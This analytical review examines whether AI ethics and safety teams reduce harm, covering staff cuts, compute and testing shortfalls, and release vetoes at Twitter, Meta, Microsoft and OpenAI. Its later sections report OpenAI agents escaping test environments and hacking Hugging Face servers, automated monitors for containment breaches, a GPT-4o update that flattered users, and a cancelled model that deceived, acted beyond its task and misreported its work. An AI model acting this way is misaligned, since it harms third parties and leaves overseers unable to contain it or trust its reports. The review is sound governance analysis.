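In 2019, practitioners seeking support often appealed to their employer's fear of bad publicity. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Deng and colleagues describe how staff now also cite the EU's data protection law and its AI Act to present their work as a condition of doing business. This argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, because executives are used to listening to them. It can work before a law takes effect, and the prospect of regulation has led companies to write policies, create jobs and set money aside.

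One participant told Ali and colleagues that unclear laws made it hard to argue for any particular measure. When another recommended software that compares how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked him whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%. He often had no legal standard to cite.

Even a clear legal risk may not produce a capable team. In a few studies of finance, hiring and health care, researchers found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. These studies date from 2020 to 2022. Hadley and colleagues describe review boards in finance and health that had considerably more power, but a board can have the authority to block a product and still lack people who can test it.

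Deng and colleagues advise that regulators, as well as regulating models and documents, should encourage or require companies to have dedicated roles, continuing training, internal review and clear routes for taking a concern to senior managers. They also warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company creates the required posts without changing its decisions. To prevent this, they suggest requiring companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found.

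This advice is the review's most direct support for requiring a team, and it goes well beyond setting a minimum number of staff. It is a sensible response to the obstacles practitioners describe. But it is not based on comparing companies that had to create such a team with companies that did not, so it is not evidence of how much a requirement would achieve.

### What interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to learn how a team fails, because participants can describe who raised a concern, who set it aside and what reason they gave. When different researchers hear similar accounts from many companies over several years, a few bad managers are unlikely to be the cause.

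The interviews are much less useful for measuring how often teams fail. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Those who refused may have had worse stories to tell, or those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. Nobody can tell from the interviews which effect was larger.

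Participants may also be unaware of problems, or unwilling to admit them. One director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem close to or after a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by watching people work, though they rarely get the access to do so. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* draws on observations of 11 governance and project meetings in 2023 and four working sessions between a data scientist and a member of the governance team. These observations revealed resistance that practitioners might not have reported in an interview.

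Neither method can show how much harm a team prevents. Staff know which of their recommendations managers rejected, but they seldom know what would have happened if managers had accepted them. They know even less about their successes, because a reviewer who persuades a company to drop a dangerous feature never finds out how many people it would have hurt.

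## What happens when a team loses staff, computing power or time?

When a company cuts an ethics or safety team, researchers can in principle compare the harm its products did before and after. For most of the well-known cuts, nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The main exception is Twitter (now X), where hate speech was about 50% higher after Elon Musk bought the company and cut its trust-and-safety staff. But the rise began before he took over, and he also changed much else.

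A cut like this is a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but that changes something they want to study. It provides good evidence if the company made the cut for reasons unrelated to its products' risks, little else changed at the time, and someone measured harm the same way before and after. Data from a similar company that made no cuts would strengthen the evidence further. None of the cases below meets all of these conditions.

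| Case | What the team lost | Harm measured before and after? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, from October 2022 | A third of trust-and-safety staff, 80% of safety engineers | Yes: hate posts and fake accounts | Owner, rules, restored accounts |
| Facebook's civic integrity team, 2020 | Its existence as a separate team | No | End of a US election and of emergency measures |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2023 | All remaining staff | No | Rapid launch of generative AI products |
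| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | Its existence as a separate team | No | Shift of the company's effort to generative AI |
| Meta's product risk reviews, 2025 | Human review of many changes | No | Looser content rules |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024 | Promised computing power, then the team itself | No | A fight over control of the company |
| OpenAI's testing before release, 2025 | Months of testing time | No | More automated tests |

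### Twitter after October 2022

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, and most of the company's employees left soon afterwards. X Corp., the platform's new parent company, later gave staffing figures to Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. According to the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, published in January 2024, the company had cut its trust-and-safety staff worldwide by a third, its safety engineers by 80%, and the moderators it employed directly by more than half.

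A rule based only on total staff would have captured the loss of a third of the team, but not the much deeper cut among engineers, who build the tools that find abuse automatically. On a platform with millions of posts a day, moderators can read only a small fraction, so losing engineers may matter more than losing the same number of moderators.

X Corp. also took 20% longer to respond to users' reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports about direct messages, by its own figures. This is the most direct sign that the cuts affected the work, but it is not proof, because the company may have received more reports or given them a lower priority. Slower responses leave hateful material online for longer, but the figures do not measure how many more people saw it.

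The best study of harm on the platform is *X under Musk's leadership*, by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025). They collected English-language posts containing known slurs from five random five-minute periods each day between January 2022 and June 2023. They then used Google's Perspective software, which estimates how toxic a text is, to remove posts that were probably harmless. To check the filter, they read 100 posts from the set before filtering and judged 44 of them harmful. Of 100 posts that remained after filtering, they judged 91 harmful. For comparison, they collected ordinary posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell".

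The table gives their estimated weekly averages. The percentages are calculated from these averages, so a few differ slightly from the study's rounded percentages.

| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on ordinary posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |
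| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |

Hate posts rose by about 38% relative to ordinary posts (1.49 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.38), so more activity on the platform explains only a small part of the increase. The figures for likes are less reliable. The increase in likes on ordinary posts is 4% in the study's introduction and 24% in its results, while its averages imply 32%. Likes on hate posts grew by more than any of these figures.

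An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that hate speech roughly doubled immediately after the purchase. The researchers attribute the difference between the two studies' results partly to an insult they have since removed from their list of slurs. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considered the newer study's longer period a strength. The newer study shows that the increase lasted for months, whereas the earlier one could have caught a brief spike.

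The study does not show that the staff cuts caused the increase. Hate speech rose just before Musk took over, when the old staff were still in place. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser moderation, because Musk had said he would reduce it. After the takeover, he restored accounts that the company had suspended for promoting hate, and the United States held midterm elections. In April 2023, the company deleted protections for transgender people from its rules on hateful conduct, and users were organising a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Both could have contributed to the very large rise in transphobic posts. Excluding the worst week lowers the overall increase in hate posts from about 50% to 44%.

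The staff cuts could still have kept hate speech high after other events had raised it, because fewer engineers and slower responses would have made the company less able to reduce it. Comparing X with another platform over the same months would have helped to test this, because the elections and the boycott would have affected both, but the researchers had no such comparison. They also lost much of their access to X's data partway through the study, and collected only one five-minute sample of ordinary posts a day in 2023. A company that cuts its safety staff can also restrict the data that outsiders need to measure the effects.

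X said it would tolerate more speech but show hateful posts to fewer people, and Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were falling. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. In 2023, posts with more likes also tended to have more views (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match). The average hate post received 2.7 likes after the purchase, compared with 2.4 before. This is only weak evidence that each hate post reached more people, but it does not support the claim that hate posts reached fewer.

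The researchers also looked for fake accounts, using signs such as identical sequences of hashtags and near-simultaneous posting. Accounts that seemed to be working together posted about as much as before, but posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks, many of them spam, became more common. The cuts therefore did not coincide with a clear rise in every kind of abuse that trust-and-safety staff work against. Musk had promised to defeat spam bots, but the study found no sign that he had succeeded.

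There is better evidence that moderation itself works. Hickey and colleagues cite research that found hate speech on Reddit fell after the platform banned hateful communities, and that posts by followers of prominent offensive users became less toxic after Twitter removed those users. Platforms need staff to make and enforce such decisions, so large cuts plausibly lead to more harm. But a ban also requires a policy that permits it and an owner who wants it. Under Musk, Twitter's staffing and policy changed together, so even a full team would probably have removed less.

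### Reorganisations at Microsoft and Meta

In March 2023 Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said its overall investment in this work was growing.

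A month before the dismissals, Microsoft had released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. The team's earlier cut from 30 people to seven may not be to blame. Microsoft was also rushing out a new kind of product, and the worst behaviour appeared mainly in long conversations, which a larger team might not have tested either. Nobody has published a count of harmful outputs from Microsoft's products before and after the cut.

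The case of Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's image generator, suggests that the team's size was not its only problem. Members warned that the tool could hurt artists by imitating their work and proposed blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did not adopt the proposal, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns. Under either account, the team had enough people to notice the hazard and suggest a remedy, and the dispute is about whether managers acted on it.

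At Meta, reorganisations have mostly moved people rather than dismissed them. In December 2020 the company, then called Facebook, broke up its civic integrity team, which had worked on election misinformation and incitement. Frances Haugen, a former member who later leaked internal documents, linked this decision to the use of Facebook by people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook replied that it had merged the team into a larger one so that it could apply the team's methods to other subjects, such as health.

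Facebook had also relaxed emergency measures it had introduced for the November election. One event a few weeks later is not enough to separate the effect of the reorganisation from the effects of that decision and the political crisis itself.

In November 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI across the company. A count of specialists might therefore have shown no loss, although most now worked in a product group. No public data show whether the advantages of that arrangement outweighed the drawbacks.

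In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks in new features. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new or complex ones.

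Automation could help if it gives experts more time for difficult cases, as Microsoft's automated screening is meant to do. It could also miss risks that a product team fails to mention in its answers. Meta regularly estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules, which could serve as a measure of harm. But it loosened several of those rules in January 2025, a few months before the report on automation. Posts that Meta now allows no longer count as violations, so the estimates could fall while users see more of them.

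### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Less than a year later, the company broke up the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that amount.

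Like other research groups at OpenAI, the Superalignment team received a regular budget that managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra computing power between reviews, but according to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage prevented more ambitious work. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

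The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Some may have had grievances, but several people gave the same account, Leike supported it publicly, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about it.

It is harder to say how far OpenAI fell short, because the promise was vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units a year or only five. If the company's supply later tripled to 300 units, even 20 units would have been less than 7% of the total, and five would have been less than 2%.

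This is why percentages of computing power need a clear definition. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%. Measured against a growing total, that share could be consistent with the least generous reading of OpenAI's promise, even though it sounds like a tenth or less of what was promised. Since the four years would have run until mid-2027, OpenAI could also have said at any point during the team's short existence that most of the computing power was still to come.

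The team's access to computing power also depended on personal influence. Its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Five of them said the shortage then became worse, although another said it had existed from the beginning. A team that must argue for its budget every quarter can lose it when an important ally leaves, even if the company's stated policy does not change.

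Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs, and Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was folding the team's work into its wider research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by promising "rigorous testing" and a close connection between safety work and the development of new models. They put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about controlling future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, and some of the reassigned staff may have been useful elsewhere.

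Other safety researchers were leaving as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) in August that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". He estimated that the number of people working on the subject had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work counts as safety.

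Nobody can measure how much harm followed from the loss of the Superalignment team, because it was studying systems that did not yet exist and could not have caused accidents. Researchers could at most compare the number of experiments it ran with the number it planned, but OpenAI has not published those figures. The case is good evidence that a public promise may not secure resources, but it doesn't show that the promised 20% was the right amount.

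### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with a new model, o3. People involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week and that one of them called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gave a similar account. All three articles rely on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm its report.

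OpenAI replied that it had automated more of its testing. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could make up for some of the lost time, but a team would need to work about 26 times as fast to run the same tests in one week as in six months. That figure somewhat overstates the speedup needed, because OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's six months making the model safer.

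Software speeds up some tests more than others. A program can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model in an hour, but a trial in which people use the model for a long laboratory task takes as long as the people need. Testers may also want to retrain a model on specialist data to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but The Decoder reports that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result from an older model, GPT-4o, and none for the newer ones.

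Longer testing may find more hazards. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, a short post based on the Financial Times article, mentions that testers took two months to uncover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. If so, a one-week test using the same methods would have missed them, which suggests that the last weeks of a long test can matter as much as the first. However, this is a single recollection reported second-hand, and better methods might now find the same abilities in days.

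Newer models may need longer tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that some problems are harder to find quickly, such as those that arise when many AI agents work together, when a task takes a long time or when a model remembers earlier work. The post proposes that a developer's own staff wait at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90, before using a new model for anything other than testing. It gives no data on how many problems each extra day would reveal.

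A long test is also less useful if the company then changes the model. The Financial Times report described tests on "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the versions were almost identical to the ones it released. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies and surveyed them about their practices. In it, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had released the same version that went through their final safety tests. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model.

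The survey also covered the longest continuous period that any outside tester had with a model before its release. Two companies reported more than two weeks. That is longer than the few days reported in 2025, but the figures are not comparable, because the survey counted only the tester with the longest access, while the Financial Times described pressure on testers more generally.

Outside testers can add skills and working hours that a company's own team lacks. OpenAI says it has given them early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards, so they could examine the models' underlying abilities. But it said in the survey that the outside testers finished only after it had made the model widely available to its own staff. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but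 that doubts remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. More testing time will also achieve little if nobody knows how to test for the hazard.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that its tests before release had not specifically measured flattery, so another month of the same tests would probably not have caught the problem.

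### How large are the teams now?

Outsiders know very little about how many people work on safety at frontier developers, or what share of the budget goes to safety. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on their safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed subjects such as dangerous abilities and monitoring models' reasoning, while Anthropic and Meta named several teams. None of the companies said what share of their employees or spending was devoted to safety.

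Even a complete set of answers would be hard to compare, because companies define safety work differently. Z.ai described its team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also counts people who study how models work internally. An engineer who builds a filter for a chatbot might belong to the safety team at one company and the product team at another, and each company has an incentive to use the definition that lets it report more safety staff.

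OpenAI told the institute that the non-profit foundation connected to it had promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with resilience to AI's risks as a main focus. Some of this will support independent testing and safety research. The money could reduce harm without adding anyone to OpenAI's own teams, so it should not count towards their resources.

The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, Musk's AI company. xAI did not return the survey, so this judgement is based on public information, and the company may have staff whose work it has not described. xAI got an F overall. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C.

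These grades cannot show that companies with larger teams do less harm. The seven experts on the panel graded a company partly on its safety research and risk management, so a company with a visible team would tend to score better even if its products were no safer. In "current harms", the category closest to a measure of results, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, ahead of Meta with a D-, although Meta named several safety teams. But this category also covers matters such as watermarks, privacy and military use, and the institute does not know how many staff most of the companies have.

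### Which shortage matters most?

Time seems to be the most serious shortage for tests before a release. Doubling the staff on a two-month study of a model's dangerous abilities will not necessarily finish it in a week. A tight launch date also makes any problems testers find harder to fix. The responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty when product teams consulted them late.

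Research on future systems depends more on computing power than on launch dates. The Superalignment team had about 25 people and a four-year goal, but it lacked the computing power to run some of its experiments. Teams at social media platforms have ongoing work and are more likely to be short of engineers and moderators. Requiring a minimum number of staff would therefore help some teams and do almost nothing for others. More of any one resource may not be enough, because all of these teams depend on managers who set the budget and the launch date.

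No published study shows that giving an ethics or safety team more staff, computing power or time reduced harm. The Twitter case comes closest, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that deep cuts probably make enforcement slower and may have helped to keep hate speech high. Because it concerns a large loss at a social media platform, it doesn't show whether a frontier developer with 200 safety researchers would prevent more harm with 300.

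Developers could produce better evidence about time without taking extra risk. After releasing a model, a company could continue the same tests for six months and record when it found each serious problem. If testers found eight out of ten problems in the first week, for example, a one-week test would have missed two. Developers could do this for each new model and publish the results, which would show whether automation has made up for the lost months.

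## Can a safety team stop or delay a release?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety staff test new models, but executives or senior committees decide whether to release them. The tests can still change a company's plans. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training, partly because of tests on a model called Astra, and in September it cancelled the release of an updated version. Outsiders know much less about what happens when a safety team objects to a launch that executives are determined to make.

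### Who has the final say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches either one. Staff test each new model and write reports on its abilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports and advises whether the model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the group's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

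The advisory group therefore has no veto, and neither do the people who run the tests. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it meets new laws. Under this framework, the company does not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. Whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment", so the rule does not stop releases automatically, and in practice whoever makes that judgement has the power to block one. The advisory group and outside experts inform the company's reasons for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate".

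Anthropic gives a safety official more formal power. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, which implies that either can refuse. In 2024 the company gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is probably much harder to overrule or dismiss than a less senior officer, but he may also be less detached because he has a large stake in the company's commercial success.

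The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a governance body to approve the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company makes a model that has reached a critical capability level generally available. The framework names several councils that might do this. Their members are mostly senior managers, and the company's chief operating officer has co-chaired the one for responsibility and safety.

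| Company | Who assesses | Who advises | Who decides, and can overrule the assessors | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff and outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | A committee oversees decisions |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Safety and research staff | Internal reviewers and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Hears of the decision before release |
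| Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) | Safety and research staff | Staff who prepare the safety case | A governance council | No stated role |

Executives at all three companies also manage the people who carry out the assessments and can reassign or dismiss them. OpenAI and Anthropic have procedures for employees to report breaches of these policies. Anthropic's policy promised protection from retaliation and allowed employees to take complaints about the officer to the board.

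The companies can also change the rules, which limits what even a safety official with a veto can enforce. OpenAI's current framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

### Warnings that did not stop a launch

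A company can set aside its testers' advice, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it launched the update because users in a trial liked it. The company called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block future launches, even when user trials had good results.

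A company can also test a model without seeking the required approval, which leaves reviewers no chance to refuse. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases, and it had more formal authority than OpenAI's testers had over GPT-4o. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied it, then acknowledged that small tests of its Bing search engine had used an early version of the model before the board reviewed it.

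These failures call for different remedies. A veto might have stopped the GPT-4o update if the testers had been confident enough to use it based on an impression. In the Indian case, the board needed a technical barrier, such as a system that blocked a model's release to users until an approval was recorded.

### The August pause

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for material to help them complete an internal test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model.

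On 7 August the company announced a concern about Astra, another unreleased model, which was not involved in the break-in. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out, based on test results and expert assessments, that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

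OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, not because it had rated Astra Critical. This more cautious standard is useful for a safety team because testers who run short of time can still argue for caution by saying that they can't rule the danger out. If they had to prove that a model was dangerous, the lack of time would help the people who wanted to launch it.

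OpenAI immediately paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results as reasons, so the assessment of Astra may not have been enough by itself to cause the wider slowdown.

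The narrower pause on Astra is better evidence that an assessment can constrain a company. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, regardless of release plans. OpenAI said the framework required it to slow work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had written the rule before it knew which model would trigger it. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from following the rule, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had moved resources towards safety.

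Neither statement identifies who made the decision, beyond saying that "we" reached a conclusion or paused the work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly supported the slowdown and wrote that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards. He or his delegate would have had the final say under the framework. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether executives followed it in full or chose a shorter pause.

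OpenAI also gave its staff a new power to stop work in progress. Automated monitors now track models that use tools during training and testing, and alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This power is stronger than any the safety staff have over a release under the company's published rules, because work stops by default and nobody has to persuade an executive first. However, it applies only to this kind of emergency, and the research team shares it.

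The pause did not stop Astra's release. On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, but that only selected testers would be able to use the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra later that month. This may be a good result, since a safety team's purpose is to make products safe enough to release, and restricting who can use a dangerous ability is a real change to the product.

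In late September, OpenAI paused training again after its agents escaped from a secure test environment for a second time, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The earlier pause had given the company time to improve its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, but it resumed training before they were good enough.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

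OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but abandoned the plan. The company confirmed this on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor both in tests of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and in tests of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

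These faults were closely tied to the model's main selling point. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Jain said the model had become more persistent, but the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A product manager who looked only at completed tasks might have considered the model an improvement. Someone had to test for the side effects and have enough influence to get the results acted on.

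*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. This suggests that staff gave the warning and executives acted on it, or at least accepted it. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the reports do not establish whether she made it, recommended it or only announced it.

Executives probably had more discretion here than in August. OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in advance, but its published levels for loss of control, the category that covers deception and unauthorised action, "remain exploratory" except for AI that improves itself. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update covered deception but set no limit that a model had to stay under. The cancellation is therefore a good sign of how much influence safety concerns had that month, but a weak guarantee for the next model,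 because different executives could have launched after seeing the same results.

The circumstances also made caution easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so its customers already had new products. The industry was under pressure after the hacks, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company with no recent product and a rival ahead of it would find the same choice much harder.

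### Why few refusals become public

The known cases are a poor guide to how often safety teams succeed. Suppose the safety teams at two companies each object to 20 planned releases. Both companies cancel one release, but the first fixes the problems in the other 19, while the second launches them unchanged. If outsiders hear only about cancellations, the two companies' records look the same. A company that fixed all 20 problems would have no cancellations and might appear to have the weakest team.

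A safety team with a strong veto may never use it, because developers who expect a review fix problems beforehand. A team that often refuses releases may be powerful, or product staff may be ignoring it until the end of development.

The record is even less reliable because of how cases become public. A company gains credit by announcing a pause, as OpenAI did in August, and has little reason to announce that it overruled its testers. But employees who lose an argument have more reason to contact a journalist than employees who win one. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

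Records of every serious objection would be more informative. A company could note what the team asked for, what managers changed and who accepted any remaining risk. Someone outside the chain of command would have to inspect the records, because a team under pressure could leave out its most awkward objections and managers could count trivial changes as successes. Even then, a pattern would take several years to appear, because a frontier developer releases so few major models a year.

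### Should safety staff work inside research?

OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff shortly before these decisions. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain became interim head. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

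The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement who all reported to Jain.

Both accounts describe separate senior staff who are responsible for separate risks, and Constantin noted that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mostly on whether people with separate leaders still make up one team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

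There is a good case for putting safety staff inside research. Most of what OpenAI changed in August was part of the research process, such as isolating experiments from the internet, monitoring models during training and training them to be more honest. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A separate safety unit would have had to ask research managers for all this, and the Superalignment team's requests for computing power had often failed. An executive in charge of both groups can order the changes directly.

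The case for a separate unit is strongest when a hazard spans several subjects. In the Hugging Face break-in, the models had the skill to attack a company and would do so to complete a task, and the test environment failed to contain them. A cyberattack specialist could assess the models' skill correctly without being responsible for their behavior or for containment. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. A team responsible for the whole process might have been more likely to notice the gap.

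But the break-in happened before the Preparedness team ceased to exist, according to the date the Financial Times gives. So a dedicated team did not prevent it, possibly because the security of test environments was never part of its job. Constantin also overstates the change by saying that no single team now "holds the whole picture". Jain oversees all the subject leaders, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews findings from every area. Still, Jain is one person, and the group's members are company leaders with other jobs. Members of the review boards that Hadley and colleagues studied struggled to contribute on time when they had other jobs.

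The right to object is harder to preserve in a merged organisation. If Glaese agrees with a warning, she can act on it faster than a separate head of safety could, because the researchers also work for her. If she disagrees, the employee has to go over their own manager's head to take the warning to the advisory group or the board. The outcome therefore depends more on the judgement of one executive, who is also responsible for research progress and so has a reason to want the work to continue.

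OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release all came after the merger, so embedding safety staff in research teams does not prevent a company from stopping. These cases don't prove that the merger helped, because the break-in and the public reaction to it gave executives strong reasons to be careful under any structure. A separate unit might also have insisted on stopping earlier. The cases fit best with an arrangement in which most safety staff work alongside researchers, while a smaller group outside research reviews all the risks and can take objections to the company's leaders. That group would need its own access to the models, or it would depend on research managers for all its information.

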